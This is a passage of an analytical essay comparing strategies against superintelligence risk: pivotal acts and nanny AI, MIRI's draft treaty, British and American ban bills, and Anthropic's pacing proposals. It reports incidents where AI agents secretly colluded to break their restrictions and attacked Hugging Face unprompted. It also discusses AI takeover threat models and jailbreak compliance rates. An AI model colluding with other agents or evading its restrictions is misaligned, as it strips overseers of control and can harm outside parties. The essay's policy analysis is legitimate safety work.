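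He also gives reasons to expect restraint. If nobody could destroy the world tomorrow, there would be no need to rush. People who had managed to align an AGI would have shown unusual competence and good sense. Most people would do worse by their own standards if they froze their current opinions, and all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are already trying to keep the future open.

But those researchers may not be the ones in charge of the first AGI. Companies are building it, and governments are taking a growing interest. Skill at engineering is also poor evidence that someone will give up power. Stopping the danger and choosing the future are harder to separate than Soares suggests. Burning the world's chips, or closing every advanced laboratory outside one country, would change who was rich and who could defend themselves, before any collective reflection began. Critch's *"Pivotal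 Act" Intentions* (2022) argues that even planning to shut down other projects by force does harm.

Soares could accept all of this and still reply that a lopsided future is better than none. The strength of that reply depends on how sure anyone can be that the alternative is extinction.

### Is a nanny any easier to align?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more technical objection, which the wiki entry *Nanny AI* summarizes. They suggested that programming a safe nanny AI would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a fully friendly AI. If they are right, building a nanny first would gain little time, because anyone who could build one safely could nearly build a friendly AI instead.

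Goertzel had already considered a stronger version of this objection, that the nanny would be the harder of the two to build, and found it implausible. He argued that keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself to become vastly more intelligent raises deep philosophical and technical problems, which the nanny would avoid by leaving its own intelligence mostly unchanged. Building the nanny would still be a very large science and engineering project, but he thought it possible within a couple of decades with an effort like the Manhattan Project.

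This answers only part of the objection, because a nanny that never rewrote itself would still have to interpret words like "disease" and "scarcity" correctly while controlling a worldwide army of robots. Goertzel admits that nobody can specify its goals perfectly. His remedy is to instruct the nanny to stay open to correction, but he concedes that it might misread that instruction too.

He also assumed that AGI would come from a design whose explicit goals its makers could write in directly. He thought the problem might be more serious if the makers only weakly understood how their system worked. The leading models of 2026 are much closer to that case. Developers train them on enormous amounts of data, and the resulting models contain no list of goals to edit.

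Yudkowsky accepts much of the objection. He argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that would stop everyone else but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. Abilities generalise, so nobody can build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that could hunt down every GPU on Earth could also kill everyone, and its builders would have to make it safe despite that. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it safe.

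Arbital treats the central question about limited AI as which act would be big enough to matter while making the AI that performs it much safer to build than one that does everything. An AI with a limited task might not need to be taught what a good future looks like, but it would still need to know a fair amount about what people care about to keep collateral damage "acceptable".

### Turchin's nanny without general intelligence

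Alexey Turchin, who also worked on the survey of local and global safety measures, responded to the problem by proposing a less intelligent nanny. *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so a superintelligent nanny would recreate the problem it was meant to solve. Turchin would build the nanny from narrow AI, software that can outperform people at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence. Its power would come from access to vast amounts of data and other resources.

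He calls the result AI Police. It would monitor every research centre capable of building AGI for early signs of forbidden work. He thinks intelligence agencies already do most of this, but AI Police would have no blind spots. He worries that it might miss problems at its own centre, as overcentralised systems often do, and wonders whether widespread transparency could work instead.

Turchin expected such a system to come from the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China. These agencies have money, data and experienced researchers, and they can use everyone else's published work without publishing their own. The logical plan for one of them would be to gain a decisive advantage and know that it had one, use that advantage to take over the world, set up global surveillance, and then either ban advanced AI research or let it advance slowly along a safe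 path.

Turchin doesn't recommend this plan, because it would mean starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage, and any lead might last no more than a year. A government that overestimated its lead could cause a world war, and one that succeeded could become totalitarian or hopelessly corrupt. He also thinks anyone who attempted a takeover would more likely be pursuing nationalistic or sectarian goals than trying to prevent superintelligence. He would much prefer that countries peacefully set up a United Nations committee on global risks, though he thinks even the committee would need AI Police.

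If Yudkowsky is right that weak systems can't stop everyone else, Turchin's plan fails. But Yudkowsky's reasoning depends on the two sides being about equally strong. The US government could close down a start-up with ordinary tools, so the premise doesn't hold there. It roughly fits two competing AI companies, and also the United States and China, where a rule against rival projects has to work too.

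The plan is also out of date. In 2018, narrow AI was advancing quickly while AGI lagged, and Turchin wanted to use that gap before it closed. General-purpose models have since closed much of it, so a government starting today might still be building its AI Police when the first AGI arrived. A narrow nanny would also do what its operators told it to, so all the worries about the nanny's goals would apply to its operators' goals instead.

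### Time pressure from within

Thomas Cederborg doubts that the people in charge of a guardian AI would take their time deciding what to do next, even though removing every rival should give them all the time they need. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (Cederborg, 2024) describes a group of researchers who have been enhancing their own intelligence in stages, trying each new method on only a quarter of the group. A limited AI then uploads them, running their minds on computers. It removes all outside competition and keeps them calm and sane for as long as they like. They can vote by majority to strip members of their votes or to launch a final AI that will reorganise the world.

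The group intends to spend a very long time checking the most popular design. Then its newest and cleverest members realise that their latest enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, these members may lose their votes and any say over the final AI. They therefore have a strong reason to push for an early launch, and they might well succeed because they are the most capable minds in existence.

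The same pressure could arise among ordinary voters. If launching the final AI took a two-thirds majority in a referendum, and the side with enough votes was shrinking every year, that side might launch its favourite design while it still could.

Haste would be dangerous because a popular design can have a terrible flaw that people overlook. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This version would give a lot of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed for many years.

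Cederborg concludes that researchers should start looking for flaws in such designs now, since they may not get the chance later. He doesn't argue for leaving rivals alone. In the discussion of his essay, one commenter argued that an act isn't pivotal unless it provides ample time. Another replied that under Arbital's definition, a pivotal act only has to improve the odds drastically. Stopping every rival could meet that standard if it replaced near-certain extinction with a hurried choice that people had a decent chance of getting right.

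The founders could also prevent the factions from choosing the launch date. Goertzel's nanny would do this by keeping control until its term ran out, even if a shrinking majority wanted to act sooner. The drawback is that the wait could last 180 years. As year 200 approached, the factions could also still fight over which AI should take control.

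## The case for a prohibition that binds everyone

Supporters of a universal prohibition would forbid everyone to build superintelligence, including the governments that police the ban. They would rely on treaties and criminal law instead of a powerful guardian AI, which would need an exemption from the rule it enforced.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would be lifted only after scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

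The demand for public support matters even if scientists reach that consensus, because people might accept that a superintelligence would be safe and still not want one, perhaps because it would take their jobs or they would rather not live alongside it. Anthony Aguirre of the institute complained at the launch that AI companies had never asked humanity for permission. A guardian AI's makers wouldn't need to ask either, and Soares would excuse them because of the emergency.

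More than 50,000 people have signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice also signed. They presumably support the prohibition for different reasons, which is roughly what Rawls meant by an overlapping consensus. But the signatories named in the institute's announcement include no heads of leading AI companies, whose work the prohibition would stop.

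The signatories also disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings fit the sentence, because a signatory can regard the prohibition as a delay if they expect scientists to solve the safety problem in ten years, or as permanent if they think scientists never will.

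### MIRI's draft treaty

The Statement leaves open how anyone would enforce it. The most detailed answer so far is MIRI's sample treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues share Yudkowsky's premise that one group's restraint does not stop the next. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but left everyone else free, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Yudkowsky concluded that the first group with an aligned AI must stop the others, whereas Scher and colleagues want governments to do it before anyone has such an AI. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and expect it might have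 to last for decades.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers might join later. The council would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and update the technical limits, and either country could veto its actions.

The treaty forbids any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a system will have that ability, so in practice the treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

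| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved techniques, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the top limit.

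These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, which people were already using in 2025, and the treaty would have banned training it again. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Old models are harder to scrap, because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and anyone could download many of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models but forbid major improvements to them.

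Inspectors would treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. They would not have to judge which projects are dangerous, but they also would not take into account how careful a laboratory is.

A limit on training is only useful if inspectors know where training could happen. The treaty would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its top speed in a low-precision number format, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach the supervised band, which starts at 10^22 operations, and about two years to reach the forbidden one, which starts at 10^24.

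Countries would have 120 days to declare every larger cluster and bring it under monitoring. Big data centres could stay where they were, in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would then check what the chips were being used for. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers while making it hard to train new models. If inspectors couldn't verify what a cluster was being used for, its owners would have to switch it off.

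New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make those processors. China's supply chain is a growing exception. As for existing chips, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think detection may be quite difficult below 100, a range that includes the limit of 16.

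The treaty would also require members to restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they think the treaty would fail without these limits, because better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous systems on home computers. If the technical body banned a line of research outright, nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish it. Specialised work, such as AI for medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue.

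To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in other countries, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. They also cite a gentler precedent, a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

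### From questions to air strikes

A member that suspects another of secretly training a large model can demand an explanation, which the accused government has to give within five days. The Executive Council can then order a challenge inspection, and the accused has 24 hours to open the site. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, demand that the country surrender its chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions. These include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing its chips, and destroying its hardware by military force.

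Article XII of the draft goes further than the Council's own powers by letting any member with credible evidence of an attempt at superintelligence take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. The member should normally try trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. Any force it uses must be proportionate, and it must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or change the target's government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

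Arms-control treaties usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think open threats deter better and written conditions make abuse harder. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These are good evidence that governments will use force to stop a technology they fear, but weaker evidence that a target would accept an attack as legitimate. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

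The treaty would treat countries that never joined more harshly than members. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment in almost all cases, and would track their purchases of many ordinary chips too. Non-members might be able to rent computing power in a member country under supervision, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw this access too. The treaty encourages members to spy on non-members. Non-members can also be targets of Protective Actions on the same terms as members, although they had no part in writing the rules.

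A member would gain little by leaving the agreement. It could withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After withdrawing, it would still be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues have in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its bomb despite sanctions. They say a single superintelligence built by a non-member would pose a danger comparable to a mass nuclear exchange.

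The legal basis for attacking a non-member is weak. The draft appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and a country outside the treaty has never agreed to treat it as one. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, governments might not care whether an attack is legal. But then the prohibition would bind non-members because the members were stronger, just as a guardian AI would bind its rivals by being stronger than them.

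### The bills in Britain and the United States

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would start with a domestic ban. The British bill comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. ControlAI published the text on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament the next day.

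ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This definition might include an AI that was very good at hacking, but would exclude a more brilliant mathematical AI that had no ability to resist the authorities.

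ControlAI's draft also targets the steps towards such a system, so that the law can apply before one exists. It lists four "precursor skills", which are an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. If a company's work materially improves one of these skills, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. Deliberately automating AI research would itself be a crime, with the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence. A person could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

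The Home Secretary would enforce all this. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems, and the Home Secretary could order a company to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. The prohibition also explicitly binds the Crown, so British ministers and generals couldn't build a superintelligence either. This is the closest either bill comes to binding its own enforcer, though the Home Secretary would be poorly placed to investigate colleagues in government.

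The bill is unlikely to become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures against risks to national security. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that members' own bills rarely get enough parliamentary time. Sobel hopes the bill will at least force ministers to face the threat, and wants Britain to raise the issue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. More than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, a milder demand than a ban. ControlAI also helped Sobel with a smaller measure, described in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties back that measure.

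The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. As part of his case, his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes earlier promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or pause if they couldn't make their systems safe. It also describes an incident at OpenAI, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover, in which more than 1,000 AI agents secretly exchanged messages and worked together to break their restrictions.

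*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, defines superintelligence much more broadly than ControlAI does. Its definition covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. If Nvidia's Jensen Huang was right that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, the bill could outlaw a product already on the market, and a new federal agency would have to supervise its destruction. The definition also covers AI that could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

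The agency would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that nobody could develop systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until the department had its staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The threshold is ten times MIRI's but still low by current standards. MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may build superintelligence, but their summary doesn't mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies, where a government would be most tempted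 to make an exception.

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. But it is unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to pass much weaker rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Objections and replies

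Many people think superintelligence is a speculative idea that distracts from the harm AI already does, and that a ban would create a lot of new police powers to prevent something that may never happen. Scher and colleagues reply that fear of superintelligence is common among people who know the technology. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would help with mass unemployment and the misuse of AI, so people who don't fear a machine takeover could still support it.

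The reply is much more persuasive to someone who is unsure about superintelligence than to someone who has ruled it out. A sceptic might not mind a ban on something they consider impossible, but the treaty would also forbid training runs that companies were already doing in 2025, which are often useful. A sceptic who worries about unemployment could also find a cheaper remedy than tracking the world's chips.

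The lost benefits are harder to dismiss, and Scher and colleagues list them among the drawbacks of their plan. Supporters of a ban usually answer that people can have the benefits without the danger. The Future of Life Institute wants AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education, and the treaty would allow them. But some benefits may come only from general systems. A hospital could train a better model for reading scans, but a medical researcher who wanted a much better general assistant would have to wait, possibly for decades. Some patients would die of diseases that a more capable AI might have helped to cure. Whether a long halt is worth these losses depends mostly on how likely someone thinks extinction is, and on how much the halt would reduce the chance.

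Another worry is that a government could use the tools for enforcing a ban against its own people. Scher and colleagues concede that centralised computing, monitored training and lists of researchers could all help an authoritarian. They suggest limiting officials' powers and having several countries oversee them, but their main reply is that the alternative is worse. They think that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

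That comparison assumes that someone would otherwise build a superintelligence and keep it obedient. If the attempt failed, or if several groups succeeded at about the same time, nobody would gain that kind of control, but the inspectors would still have their powers from the first day. The treaty also gives China's government a role in interviewing foreign AI researchers, and its drafters suggest in a footnote that countries might consider treating deliberate work on superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The home country's officials may sit in on an interview to prevent misconduct, but this might not reassure a researcher who has fallen out with that government.

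Secret projects are probably the most serious practical problem. Hiding a training run on the scale of 2025's largest would take thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a staff who all kept quiet. The treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and allow up to 20 surprise inspections per country each year. These measures look reasonably strong against a large project, but Scher and colleagues admit they are much weaker against a few researchers pursuing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers. They also considered destroying all AI chips, after which a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, but decided against it because they think monitoring can work and want people to be able to keep using existing AI.

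This problem has become harder over time. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, in late 2025. They warned that once an AI could do a large part of AI research by itself, inspectors would have to control how people used finished models as well as how they trained new ones, which would be far more intrusive. By July 2026, the developers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" thought they might be close to that point. The draft's limits on training may therefore no longer be enough.

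The most common objection is that no government will agree. Neither the British nor the American government supports a ban, and Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MIRI answers that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a frightening accident could change minds quickly. It suggests working up to the treaty in stages. Countries would first promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then set up secure channels between officials, then give advance notice of large training runs, and finally accept limits on training. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the early stages, but neither country has agreed to anything like limits on training.

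Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that agreement is possible in principle because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty (Browne 2026). This seems right, but a president who expects to control superintelligence will see it as a prize, as Trump evidently does. Browne's argument would persuade such a president only after someone had shown that the winner of the race would lose control too.

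Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the risk, but understanding it doesn't always lead to support for a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal to end the competition. Casar acknowledged that others object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, since foreign projects could continue. ControlAI's bill has the same gap because it applies only to work in Britain. Both bills would require their governments to seek a worldwide ban, but neither could force other countries to accept one.

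### How equal is a ban that two states run?

MIRI's treaty is more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one important way, because the United States and China would give up superintelligence along with everyone else, whereas the nuclear powers kept their bombs. The two countries would also have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

The United States and China would still have more power than the other members. A French company would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized model, but France could not send inspectors to approve an American run. Any member may suggest an amendment, but the two countries on the Council decide, and their decision binds everyone. Together they could raise the training limit or allow exceptions for their own projects. The other members could only object or leave, and they would lose their chips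 if they left.

Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic because the United States and China lead in AI, no treaty could work without them, and a small Council can act faster than a large one. They also expect the Council to grow. These are sensible reasons for two countries to run the treaty at the start, but the arrangement doesn't protect the other countries if the two later decide to build superintelligence together.

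The treaty would be hard to enforce between the United States and China because each can protect itself. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the Council, so either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories. A formal finding that it had cheated would presumably need its agreement too. Each would gather its own intelligence on the other, and Article XII would let it act alone on what it found. The treaty's last resort against a cheating superpower is therefore an attack by the other one, which is close to what advocates of deterrence propose without any treaty.

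The same need for consensus makes the limits hard to change. Either country could stop the other from loosening them, which is useful if a government comes under pressure from its AI companies, but could also block tighter limits when better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous. The head of the technical body could impose a stricter limit in an emergency, but it would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

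Even a rule that applies equally can burden one side more. The United States would give up its lead in AI models, as Scher and colleagues concede. But China's chip industry is behind, and the treaty would restrict research into better ways of making AI chips. Members would also need the Council's consensus to sell chip-making equipment to one another, so Washington could keep China from buying the machines it needs to catch up. Beijing might reasonably see the treaty as a way to preserve the American lead in chips for as long as the ban lasted.

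## The case for keeping a trusted developer ahead

Some people who take the danger seriously think no government will adopt a ban, so they expect someone to build very powerful AI whatever campaigners do. They want the most careful developer to build it first, and they would keep that developer ahead by slowing its rivals, without forbidding anyone to compete.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built its business on this idea. Lawfare quotes the company calling its business a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic wants safety-focused developers at the frontier rather than less careful ones.

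### Why a careful developer would keep going

The main argument, which an analysis from Fudan University attributes to Anthropic, is that a careful developer that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially while its competitors carried on as before. A pause would need well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop together and verify one another's compliance. In its draft treaty, MIRI starts from much the same observation but concludes that governments must stop everyone, whereas Anthropic tries to stay in front.

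A lead also gives a developer more time. Suppose a company wants to spend two extra months testing a model. It would lose first place if its nearest rival were three weeks behind, but not if the rival were a year behind. Anthropic argues that governments feel the same pressure and will hesitate to regulate in a close race.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also believes a leading company can improve the others by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the approach works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

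The argument depends on how the leader uses its lead. A company a year ahead could spend two months on tests, or it could start its next model early and extend its lead to fourteen months.

### From holding China back to slowing everyone down

Anthropic published four proposals in 2026, each placing greater demands on Anthropic itself than the last. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, identifies Chinese laboratories as the rivals. The main fear is that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI to repress its citizens and gain a military advantage over democracies. American models were then at least several months ahead, and Anthropic thought the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

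They would do it mainly by limiting China's access to chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese laboratories partly make up the difference by smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres. Renting is legal because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. Chinese laboratories also copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers. Anthropic asked Washington to close the chip loopholes, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad, none of which would limit an American laboratory.

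The paper's evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful mostly concerns misuse. When US government testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a good reason to worry about criminals using DeepSeek's model, but much weaker evidence about which country's laboratories would keep control of a superintelligence.

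In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules that would bind Anthropic too. Anthropic had previously focused on transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. Democracies would also form a coalition to share chips and deny them to adversaries, though any country that met its standards could join.

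The government soon showed that it could already stop Anthropic. The day after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Parekh writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) that the government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Amodei had asked for a power limited to the four dangers, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

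By September, Amodei wanted to slow development as well as test its results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when studying the weak models of the time to prevent later dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers had plenty to learn from the models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

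Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

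According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver because companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes possible agreements with China ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Export controls would continue in the meantime.

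In the May paper, Anthropic had expected the American lead to grow partly because frontier models would help build their successors, but Amodei was now warning that the same process could outrun people's ability to control it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks, submit it to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The remaining principle would slow recursive self-improvement by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a powerful new model before using it to develop more advanced ones.

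Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, which freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

| Proposal | Rivals it would restrain | Means | Restraint on Anthropic |
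| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *2028*, May | Chinese laboratories | Fewer chips, less access to American models | None |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June | Countries outside a democratic coalition; other large American developers | Chip controls; mandatory tests and power to block releases | The same tests and blocking power |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Frontier companies in democracies; China | Evaluators and agreed limits on pace; export controls and negotiation | Embedded evaluators, adopted voluntarily |
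| *Part 2*, November | American frontier companies; China | Five legal requirements, including the 60-to-90-day wait; export controls | A 14-day wait, a delayed model and paused releases, all voluntary |

The chip controls are supposed to let a country slow down without losing its lead. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Two 90-day waits add up to about six months, but the lead would shrink by less than that because people and older models could keep working during each wait. Even so, a country that waited while its rival didn't would gradually lose its lead unless something slowed the rival too.

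A columnist in The New Indian Express doubts that chip controls can end the race. The column draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race, developed at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the version called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops doing this when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. If that is right, Amodei would do better to spend less effort on chip controls and more on showing Beijing what went wrong at Hugging Face.

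### What the companies and Washington did

Amodei's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for his September essay within hours. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, remained opposed. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Huang considers the risks overblown.

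Some of this support was weak. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk posted "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would not affect the most worrying process, AI building better AI inside the company. The New Indian Express reports that a month earlier Musk's company had helped defeat a plan for an industry self-regulator. The heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had each telephoned Trump to complain that the plan would entrench the top three laboratories. None of the three chief executives who endorsed Amodei's essay that weekend said how fast AI development should proceed.

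Trump rejected new AI guardrails, calling the fear of AI a hoax and writing that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

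All three men accept half of the case for a trusted leader. They want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they don't think it should use the lead to slow down. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump even argued that winning would help deal with the risks. Winning might help against a Chinese cyberattack, but it wouldn't help if an American company lost control of its own system, which is roughly what had just happened at OpenAI.

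The administration shifted slightly later in September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, as Amodei notes, advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Evaluators might make a company more careful, but they don't limit how fast it may build.

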